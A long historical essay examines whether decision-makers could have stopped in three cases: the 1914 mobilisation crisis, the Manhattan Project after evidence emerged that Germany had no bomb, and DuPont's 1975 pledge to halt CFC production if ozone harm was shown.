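A country that mobilised first would briefly have more men at the border. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, told his government on 29 July that once Germany began, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) estimates that the first country to mobilise could gain a lead of at most two to four days, because governments during the crisis noticed most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Many leaders thought that a delay of one to three days could be serious, so even this short lead seemed worth having. Prussia's war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, was less anxious and suggested at one point that Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still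 finish first.

Germany's war plan made the problem much worse. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia's army would take longer to assemble. The plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, therefore sent most of the German army west first. It allowed six weeks to defeat France before the army turned east (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). The route west ran through neutral Belgium and past the fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction and its bridges and tunnels. German troops had to take Liège before the Belgians could strengthen its defences or blow up the bridges. Special units were therefore to attack as soon as Germany mobilised, long before the rest of the army was ready.

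Germany, unlike other countries, had no plan for mobilising and then waiting at the frontier. Its troops entered Luxembourg on 1 August, the day it ordered mobilisation. Russia, whose army was the slowest to mobilise, had good reason to begin early as a precaution. But Germany hoped to beat France before Russia was ready, so German generals saw each day of Russian preparation as a reason to attack soon. France, which would be attacked first, could not safely wait either.

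### The Tsar changes his mind twice

Russia's government at first decided to mobilise against Austria-Hungary only, and announced this on 28 July, partly as a warning not to invade Serbia. Its generals then told the ministers that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation and would have to improvise one. They warned that the resulting confusion on the railways would hamper any later mobilisation against Germany. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, said that a general mobilisation would be impossible once a partial one had begun.

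Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July. That evening, before the army had telegraphed the order to its districts, he received a message from his cousin, Kaiser Wilhelm II, and cancelled the order. Only a partial mobilisation went ahead. Reversal was still easy then because it took one decision by the Tsar and a call to the telegraph office.

The next afternoon the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed Nicholas to reinstate the order. The Tsar objected that he would be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths, but gave way. Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich with the news and told him he could now smash his telephone, so that the Tsar could not change his mind again. The order went out at six o'clock.

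On 31 July Nicholas wrote to Wilhelm that it was "technically impossible" to stop Russia's preparations. In the same telegram, reproduced in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, he promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. Russia could have kept this promise, because its army could wait once it had assembled. But the promise was of little use to Germany, whose plan depended on beating France before the Russian army was ready.

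Stopping mobilisation may have been technically possible. At 2 a.m. on 30 July, according to a British wartime chronology reproduced in *On This Day*, Russia offered to stop mobilising if Austria-Hungary dropped the demands that infringed Serbia's sovereignty. Germany did not pass the offer on to Vienna. Russia had not yet ordered general mobilisation, and Sazonov may only have been playing for time, but he evidently thought he could promise a halt.

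Van Evera suspected that the generals had also exaggerated the difficulty of a partial mobilisation. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, so they thought it dangerous to leave the German frontier unguarded, even if the railways could handle a partial mobilisation. Yanushkevich later gave this as his reason, saying that a partial mobilisation might have caused "a terrible disaster". The ministers knew little about railways and could not easily tell whether their generals meant that a partial mobilisation was impossible or unwise.

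The telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar may not have been a sincere attempt at peace. Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, reports that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wrote the first one for the Kaiser when he was concerned about who would be blamed for a war. The historian Fritz Fischer called the Kaiser's efforts a theatrical performance. The historian Sidney Fay thought the Kaiser believed in his own mediation and was angry to learn from the Tsar about Russian preparations that had begun five days earlier. If Fay was right, messages meant to calm the crisis also gave the Kaiser a new reason for alarm.

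### "Halt in Belgrade"

The most promising compromise came from the Kaiser. On the morning of 28 July he read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and concluded that Austria-Hungary no longer had any reason for war. He proposed that its army occupy territory near Belgrade, the Serbian capital just across the border, and hold it until Serbia kept its promises. Austria-Hungary would get a visible success and a guarantee, and Serbia would survive, so Russia might not need to fight.

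Žukas recounts that when Bethmann passed the message on to Vienna, he left out the Kaiser's view that war was no longer justified. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day, and it remains unclear whether its leaders ignored the Kaiser's wishes or never learned of them.

Bethmann, the German chancellor, did not press for a settlement until the night of 29–30 July. He had hoped to confine the war to Serbia because he thought Russia was bluffing. News of Russia's partial mobilisation changed his mind, and at three in the morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, refusing to let it drag Germany "into a world conflagration". Later on 30 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, gave Austria-Hungary the opposite advice, urging it to mobilise against Russia and warning that every hour of delay made the situation worse.

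Britain also acted late. On 29 July its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Germany that he could obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary if it accepted mediation, and warned that Britain would probably fight if a continental war broke out. On 31 July he went further, saying that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey had probably not yet drafted this message when Berlin learned of Russia's general mobilisation. Reliable confirmation reached Berlin shortly before noon that day, and Germany began its own preliminary measures about an hour later.

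In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg points out that governments became interested in compromise because their rivals' military measures had convinced them that the danger was real. This complicates the argument that diplomacy needed only a few more days, though he accepts much of it. Without the Russian mobilisation, Bethmann might have gone on believing that Russia was bluffing. The mobilisation persuaded him to change course but left him almost no time to do so.

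No one had worked out the terms of a settlement. Sazonov spoke on 27 July of teaching Serbia a lesson while sparing its sovereign rights, but it is still unclear what he would have offered. Trachtenberg found it astonishing that governments gave so little attention to what a settlement might contain. A detailed proposal ready by 25 July would have had a much better chance than the same idea five days later.

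### The Kaiser's question on 1 August

Late in the afternoon of 1 August, just after the Kaiser had signed the mobilisation order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. Wilhelm, delighted at the thought of fighting only Russia, told Moltke to send the whole army east.

Moltke refused. According to the historian Barbara Tuchman's account, which Van Evera quotes, he said that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the Kaiser would end up with "a disorganized mob of armed men" without supplies. Wilhelm then telegraphed King George V that for technical reasons he could not cancel the mobilisation. He wrote that he would still refrain from attacking France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality with its fleet and army. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding,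 and that night Wilhelm let the advance west proceed.

Hermann von Staab, a general who had served in the general staff's railway department, learned of this exchange only after the war. Tsouras (2013) describes him as outraged by the insult to his department. In 1925 Staab published a book to show that the railways could have moved four armies, a million men in total, to the east within ten days.

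Staab wanted to defend his colleagues' reputation, and he made his calculations years later, without time pressure. Still, he knew the railways well, and his claim is a serious challenge to the word "impossible". It answers Moltke's other worries less well. An army that reached the east in ten days would still have needed food, ammunition and a plan of attack. Ten days was also a long delay for generals who worried about losing a single day. Moltke expected France to attack sooner or later if Germany fought Russia, so he would have thought the move reckless even if every train had run on time.

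The German general staff caused part of the difficulty itself. In 1913 it stopped updating its plan for a main deployment in the east, so Moltke had no such plan ready to use in August 1914. Planners could keep such choices open. Austria-Hungary faced possible wars with Serbia and Russia, and its staff's plan included a deadline for switching. According to *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy*, it could stop or reroute its transports until the fifth day of mobilisation without losing much time.

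### Whether leaders lost the option or declined it

The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known account of the war as an accident of planning. He wrote that it was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). He developed the idea in *War by Time-Table* (Taylor, 1969), where he also observed that the deterrent had failed to deter. On this reading, staff officers gave away the option to change course years earlier by writing plans that nobody could interrupt, and the politicians discovered this only when they tried to use it.

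Taylor's account fits Germany better than Russia, because Germany had no way to mobilise and wait. But Van Evera notes that Germany apparently decided to attack after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. If so, more flexible Russian timetables might not have prevented the war. Wilson (1914), the American chargé d'affaires in St Petersburg, telegraphed at 3 p.m. on 30 July, three hours before the order for general mobilisation went out, that most embassies there already considered war inevitable.

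Van Evera's own explanation is what he called the cult of the offensive, the conviction among soldiers and politicians across Europe that attackers would win quickly. In fact, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a mathematical proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch's calculation leaves out that the defenders are behind cover while the attackers cross open ground.

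If defence was so strong, a country that mobilised a few days late would have lost little. Russia could have left its German frontier thinly guarded for a while, and Germany could have held its border with France and fought only in the east. On Van Evera's reading, then, leaders could still have stopped with bearable losses, but they did not because they greatly overestimated those losses. Better evidence about modern weapons might have helped them more than better timetables.

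One objection is that some of the soldiers Van Evera describes were less confident than they sounded. Trachtenberg cites research by Stig Förster showing that Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, and that some general staff studies concluded that the Schlieffen Plan's main goal was unachievable. A general who doubts that he can win quickly has less reason to fear losing a day. Moltke may still have feared delay because he thought Germany's chances were already poor and would keep getting worse.

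Trachtenberg is wary of any account in which military schedules force unwilling politicians into war, because it excuses those politicians. He argues that Russia's leaders understood the risk they were taking. They knew that Germany's plan depended on speed, and they would have had no need to hide their early preparations if they had thought them harmless. Sergei Dobrorolsky, the general in charge of Russian mobilisation, later wrote that the decisions of 24 July had already made war certain, though Trachtenberg thinks this too extreme. On his reading, Russia's leaders could have held back but chose to take the risk, partly because a threat without risk would not have persuaded anyone.

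The civilian leaders did not know everything about the plans, however. The German army kept the planned attack on Liège so secret that Bethmann, and possibly the Kaiser, did not know about it. Albertini believed that Sazonov expected to keep general mobilisation secret for a while and did not realise that the army would announce it on red posters. The German ambassador astonished officials at the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one in his hand. These men probably knew, as Trachtenberg says, that mobilisation could well lead to war, but not how little time it would leave them to prevent one.

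Two other contributors to the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, hold Germany much more responsible. Copeland argues that its leaders preferred a continental war in 1914 to a limited punishment of Serbia, because Russia was growing stronger. Russia was planning to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent, and Bethmann later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". On 26 July, four days before Russia's general mobilisation, Moltke drafted the demand that Belgium let German troops through, according to *The First World War*. The draft fits Copeland's view that the exact order of the mobilisations matters little, though it does not prove that Moltke had decided on war. If Copeland is right, Germany declined to stop while it still could, and France and Russia mobilised because they thought Germany had left them no peaceful choice.

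Germany's late peace efforts are harder for Copeland to explain. Van Evera suggests that Germany's leaders were willing to fight France and Russia but not Britain as well, and tried to back out after 29 July, when they realised that Britain would probably fight. By then Austria-Hungary was at war and Russia was mobilising. Germany's leaders had passed up the chance to change course earlier, when it would have been easier.

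Historians still disagree about which of these accounts is best. For decades after Fischer published his first book on the subject in 1961, many accepted his view that Germany was mainly responsible. More recent work, especially Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), gives more weight to decisions in Russia, France and Serbia, and Fischer's defenders have strongly resisted it. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus of the past century as fragile and short-lived. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, expected the disagreement to last forever and found it discouraging that scholars still cannot say what leaders should have done to avoid the war.

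## The Manhattan Project after Germany was found to have no bomb

Historians still argue about whether generals were right in 1914 when they told their rulers that it was too late to stop. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a clearer case. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 Allied investigators found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. The American bomb was still unfinished, and the government could have halted the work. One scientist left, but the others carried on, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

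### A condition that nobody wrote down

The fear was reasonable. Scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom in 1938, and the country still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. Tsouras adds that after Allied commandos damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, used in one kind of nuclear reactor, the Germans quickly repaired it.

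Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and spent months deciding whether to work on one. He persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that fear of the Germans was his only reason for taking part.

For scientists like Rotblat, this reasoning amounted to an unwritten if-then commitment to stop building a bomb if Germany was not building one. The trigger was unusual because it was evidence that a danger had gone away, which removed the reason for doing something dangerous. No one had settled what would count as proof, who would announce it, or what the scientists would then do.

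### What the Allies learned, and who heard

In late 1943 the American army set up a small unit of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, to follow the advancing Allied armies and find out how far German research had got. Two physicists in Italy thought Germany would need at least ten years to build a bomb. In Paris the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory German scientists had used, said the Germans had made little progress, but many of the investigators did not fully trust him.

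Better evidence came from Strasbourg, where Germany had placed several leading scientists at the university. The Alsos team arrived with the army in November 1944. The captured scientists would not talk, so Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the mission, read their papers. Big Think reports that the Germans had not worked out how to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one "in a reasonable time", according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

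General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, waited longer to rule out a German bomb. The German army had taken about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Belgium in 1940, and he thought the Allies could not be sure Germany had no bomb while the ore remained hidden. His men found most of it in April 1945. On 23 April he reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that there no longer seemed to be any possibility of Germany using an atomic bomb in the war.

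The news reached other people at different times. Rotblat, who had moved in early 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, remembered hearing it in October, before the Strasbourg discovery. He heard it from James Chadwick, who headed the British scientists on the project and had access to intelligence reports. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed Rotblat, was surprised by the date and said that Los Alamos did not hear of the Alsos findings until much later. According to The New York Review of Books, Chadwick passed on the news after Strasbourg. The earlier date is plausible if British intelligence already had its own evidence. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, argues that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that Germany would have no bomb and did not tell the Americans.

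By the end of March 1945, four months after Strasbourg, the project had cost $1,493 million, more than three-quarters of it for construction. About 79,000 people worked at the main site in Tennessee, 32,000 of them still building it. Another 6,500 ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, and Los Alamos employed about 6,100. In December 1942 the project's leaders had chosen to build three large plants, each using a different method, because they expected at least one to fail. None failed, and none was so much better that the leaders felt able to abandon the others.

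### One scientist leaves

Rotblat already had doubts. At dinner with the Chadwicks in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. In his article *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat recalled Groves calling this the "real purpose", but in the 1989 interview he remembered "one purpose", a much weaker claim. He had also seen how much money and labour the Americans needed, and doubted that Germany could do the same during a war. Chadwick's news convinced him to ask to leave.

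The head of security at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the security chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues gave him a party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than in Rotblat's account, though no less noble.

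Rotblat later described why others had stayed, drawing on conversations before he left and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He was judging colleagues who had made the opposite choice to his, which is a reason for some caution about his estimate of their motives.

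### The arguments of 1945

The physicist Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked, raised the question openly. A pacifist before the war, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and Oppenheimer attended.

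In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson recalled that about twenty people met, probably between January and April 1945, to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that countries would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and asked whether they should do so without knowing that such a weapon was possible. The scientists also suspected that the army would keep an untested bomb secret after the war. They agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, so that governments would know about it when they planned the peace.

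This was a serious argument, but it depended on testing the bomb before the San Francisco conference. The conference opened on 25 April, and the first test did not take place until 16 July. The delegates met without knowing about the bomb, and the work continued.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory argued about how to use the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic energy, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Seven Chicago scientists under James Franck replied on 11 June with the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and make international control of atomic weapons harder. They wanted a demonstration in an uninhabited place first. According to the notes to Rabinowitch (1945), in *The Franck Report*, the project's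 authorities were so angry that they inked out sentences in every copy.

Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the Interim Committee on scientific matters. In their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they recognised an obligation to use the bomb to help save American lives and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in Byers, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, 2002).

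Leo Szilard had helped to start the American programme in 1939 by drafting a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago addressed *A Petition to the President of the United States* to President Truman. The signatories included the physicist Eugene Wigner, an assistant director of the laboratory, and many junior chemists and research assistants. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that with Germany's defeat "this danger is averted". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard's first draft had opposed any use of the bomb. By July, however, even the project's strongest critics were not asking the government to stop making bombs.

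The museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces what happened to the petition. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, scientists signed it readily until the military stopped it from circulating. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures. Szilard gave the Chicago petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to Groves, who did not send it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

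### Why the work went on

Curiosity and absorption in the work probably explain much of why scientists at Los Alamos stayed on the project. The physicist Richard Feynman said near the end of his life that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. The Chicago scientists had largely solved their main technical problems by 1944, and they produced most of the organised dissent, which supports this explanation. But the laboratories also differed in that Szilard and Franck worked in Chicago and Oppenheimer discouraged protest at Los Alamos. And curiosity cannot explain why the officials who could have cancelled the project did not.

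Those officials had spent a fortune, so they may have continued in order to avoid admitting that they had wasted it. But they also had a sound reason to finish, because even someone who ignored all past spending could have thought the bomb worth the remaining cost. Groves expected to spend another $457 million by the end of June 1945, less than a third of what he had already spent, and to have the first bomb ready about a month later. The best evidence that past commitments mattered in themselves is Groves's note of a conversation with the undersecretary of war on 27 March 1945. He had said that flinching from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work.

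Secrecy kept many people from asking whether to stop. Most of the workforce did not know they were making a bomb, so news about Germany could not have changed their minds. Secrecy also kept dissenters apart. The army told Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, and Rotblat could not give his reasons for leaving. Scientists who feared for their careers might have found it easier to leave as others left, since a group would have been harder to punish than one person, but they had little chance to learn how many others agreed. Wilson's group did discuss the question together, however, and decided to continue. Germany's surrender on 8 May was public, and Byers finds that it had little effect on the plans for using the bomb. If secrecy had been the main obstacle to stopping, the surrender should have made far more difference.

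The war with Japan gave people a strong new reason to continue. The Allies were planning an invasion for November and expected enormous casualties. Groves saw no prospect of a Japanese bomb, so deterrence was no longer the purpose, but a weapon that might end the war sooner was still worth having. Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs were necessary to make Japan surrender, but the belief that they might help was enough to keep people working in 1945. That belief does not explain why officials planned to keep developing the bomb after Japan's defeat.

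They had made those plans before anyone read the Strasbourg papers. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a memorandum, which Churchill later enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. They agreed that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan, and that their countries should continue to develop atomic energy together for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat. Groves wrote in April 1945 that the United States had to keep its lead, and his plans for peacetime included improving the bomb.

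A wider purpose therefore best explains the government's behaviour, though it is hard to say when the purpose widened. Groves told Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan", and the project's military committee had favoured a Japanese target in May 1943. But one of its reasons was that Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode, so the committee was still thinking about a race with Germany. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves recalled that on 30 December 1944 Roosevelt was willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary to make it surrender. This was weeks after Strasbourg, so even against Germany the bomb was no longer only a response to a German bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual change from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon.

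### A promise the government never made

One could object that this was not a failed commitment because the government had never promised to stop, and that is largely right. It wanted a bomb for several reasons, and when one no longer applied, it acted on the rest. Groves and the undersecretary agreed in March 1945 that Germany's defeat would end the race but would not remove "the necessity for going ahead". Someone who thinks the bomb shortened the war may believe that they chose well.

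The objection is weaker as a defence of the scientists who had joined only because of Germany. They could have left, as Rotblat did, though many of them had sincere new reasons to stay. Their departure would not necessarily have ended the project, because the officials with the authority to stop it were not pursuing the bomb only because of Germany. Earlier news might have mattered more. If Watson is right about what the British knew, the Americans could have learned it when they had spent less and had fewer plants running, but the committee's choice of a Japanese target in 1943 makes it doubtful that they would have stopped even then.

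The evidence that Germany had no bomb, which many scientists had implicitly been waiting for, arrived before the American bomb was ready, but it changed almost nothing. The option to stop went unused, although it was physically possible throughout. Stopping would have meant writing off the plants and perhaps losing the lead over the Soviet Union.

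## CFCs: a promise to stop if the evidence came in

During the Manhattan Project, the condition for stopping existed only in the minds of some of the scientists, but in 1975 the chemical company DuPont published one in a newspaper. DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), said it would stop making them if there was good enough evidence that they harmed the ozone layer, as two chemists had recently argued they would. Almost thirteen years later, it announced that it would stop. By then governments had agreed to halve production, and they later ended nearly all of it. It is less clear how much DuPont's promise contributed to this, and the CFCs already in the air will go on destroying ozone for decades.

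Researchers at General Motors discovered in the 1920s that CFCs were useful as refrigerants. The new gases were cheap and nontoxic, unlike some earlier refrigerants (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, as the propellant in spray cans, to blow the bubbles in insulating foam and to clean metal parts in electronics. By the early 1970s, spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use.

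### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, part of the upper atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, set out to learn what would eventually happen to these CFCs.

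They published their answer in the journal *Nature* in 1974. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen. When the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine:

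Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule, and it can destroy many thousands before it ends up in a compound that sinks and washes out in the rain.

Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs might stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. If they were right and people waited for measurable damage before acting, CFCs that nobody could remove would already have built up in the atmosphere.

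### What DuPont promised

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on spray cans that used CFCs. It cited a Harvard scientist's prediction that the ozone layer would shrink by 10 percent within 15 years if use continued at the same rate (summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, 1975).

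DuPont responded in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, saying it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of the gases caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. A position paper by the campaign group Greenpeace (1997) quotes the advertisement.

The advertisement was an if-then commitment with a fairly clear action and a vague trigger. DuPont did not say who would decide whether evidence was reputable, how large the hazard had to be, or whether a prediction of ozone loss would count before anyone had measured it. It also set no deadline for stopping. Maxwell and Briscoe quote another version of the pledge from the same year, in which the company would act if credible research demonstrated "a significant threat to health or the environment". That version covered more kinds of harm but seemed to require more serious harm.

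Greenpeace reports that two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". Greenpeace treats this as a sign of bad faith, but the chairman may have thought the promise would cost the company nothing. Someone so sure the danger was imaginary was also likely to demand a lot of proof.

DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the question. Meanwhile, DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

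### Thirteen years of changing evidence

Shoppers acted before the evidence came in. In February 1975 about 43 million Americans watched an episode of the sitcom *All in the Family* in which a character blamed hairspray for destroying the ozone. Later that year Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. Oregon passed a ban. In 1978 the federal government banned nearly all remaining use of CFCs in American spray cans.

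Replacing CFCs in spray cans was fairly easy, but the American companies that made CFCs lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans because most European governments had rejected the American approach. The fall in demand also left American factories with spare capacity, so for more than a decade producers could not raise prices faster than inflation. Companies that saw this had reason to expect that stopping alone would mostly help their competitors.

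In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the controls to other uses. DuPont helped organise an industry group to oppose this. The scientific case then seemed to weaken, as new academy reports in the early 1980s put the likely loss at only 2 to 4 percent. The Reagan administration also had little interest in further regulation.

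DuPont now stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became the company's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". This was a sound commercial judgement as long as CFCs remained legal. But DuPont's promise was still in force, and although it didn't require the company to prepare for stopping, halting the research made it harder to keep.

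In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third from earlier decades. Scientists had expected a slow, slight thinning around the world. Their models lacked reactions that occur on the surfaces of cloud particles in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. A ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air in which these clouds form, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency. The reactions convert chlorine into forms that sunlight can quickly break apart in spring, when ozone destruction begins.

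In 1985 nobody knew whether chlorine or natural changes in the weather had caused the ozone hole, and scientists argued about it for two years. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because it revived public alarm before anyone had proved the cause.

World production was also rising again. It had stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, as DuPont noted in a 1986 statement, but growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had since made up for the loss of the American spray can market. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used the latest models and found that continued growth caused significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further, and in September the company publicly supported an international limit.

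A year later, on 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by around the end of the century. The EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred to take 20 or 30.

Early in 1988 three American senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. Heckert replied on 4 March. According to the Greenpeace case study *Du Pont*, he stood by the promise but denied that the evidence called for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, published its review of the measurements. The panel found that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969 over a broad band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe, and it attributed the Antarctic hole mainly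 to CFCs.

Nine days after the panel reported, DuPont called for a total phase-out. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that, according to the company, the new findings had convinced it that the treaty's 50 percent cut was too small. Measured ozone losses over populated countries had evidently met DuPont's standard of evidence, which the models and the Antarctic hole had not. DuPont kept its promise in the end, but nobody outside the company knew beforehand what evidence would be enough, and perhaps DuPont didn't know either.

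Governments then tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to January 1996. According to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation, DuPont had testified in January 1990 that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Poorer countries had until 2010. By 2021, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances had dropped to 1.35 percent of its 1986 level.

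### Why it was still possible to stop

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, so a few decisions could change the whole industry. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so it could give them up much more easily than a company that depended on them for most of its income.

Substitutes were also feasible, although they were expected to cost 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because the refrigerant in a refrigerator was a tiny part of its price. They worried more about having to scrap equipment that people already owned, so they wanted a gradual change. In 1986 the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, which gave regulators a much stronger case for a phase-out.

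None of this stopped a country from letting others bear the cost while it kept using cheap CFCs. In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett (2003) gives the treaty's trade rules much of the credit for solving this problem. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members.

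Suppose a country gains 10 by staying outside the treaty and using cheap CFCs, but loses export sales worth 20 × *s*, where *s* is the members' share of the world market. If members make up a quarter of the market, the country loses 5 and does better outside. If they make up three-quarters, it loses 15 and does better to join. Joining becomes the better choice once members make up more than half the market. The trade rules thus made giving up CFCs a reinforcing exit, because each country that joined gave the rest a stronger reason to follow.

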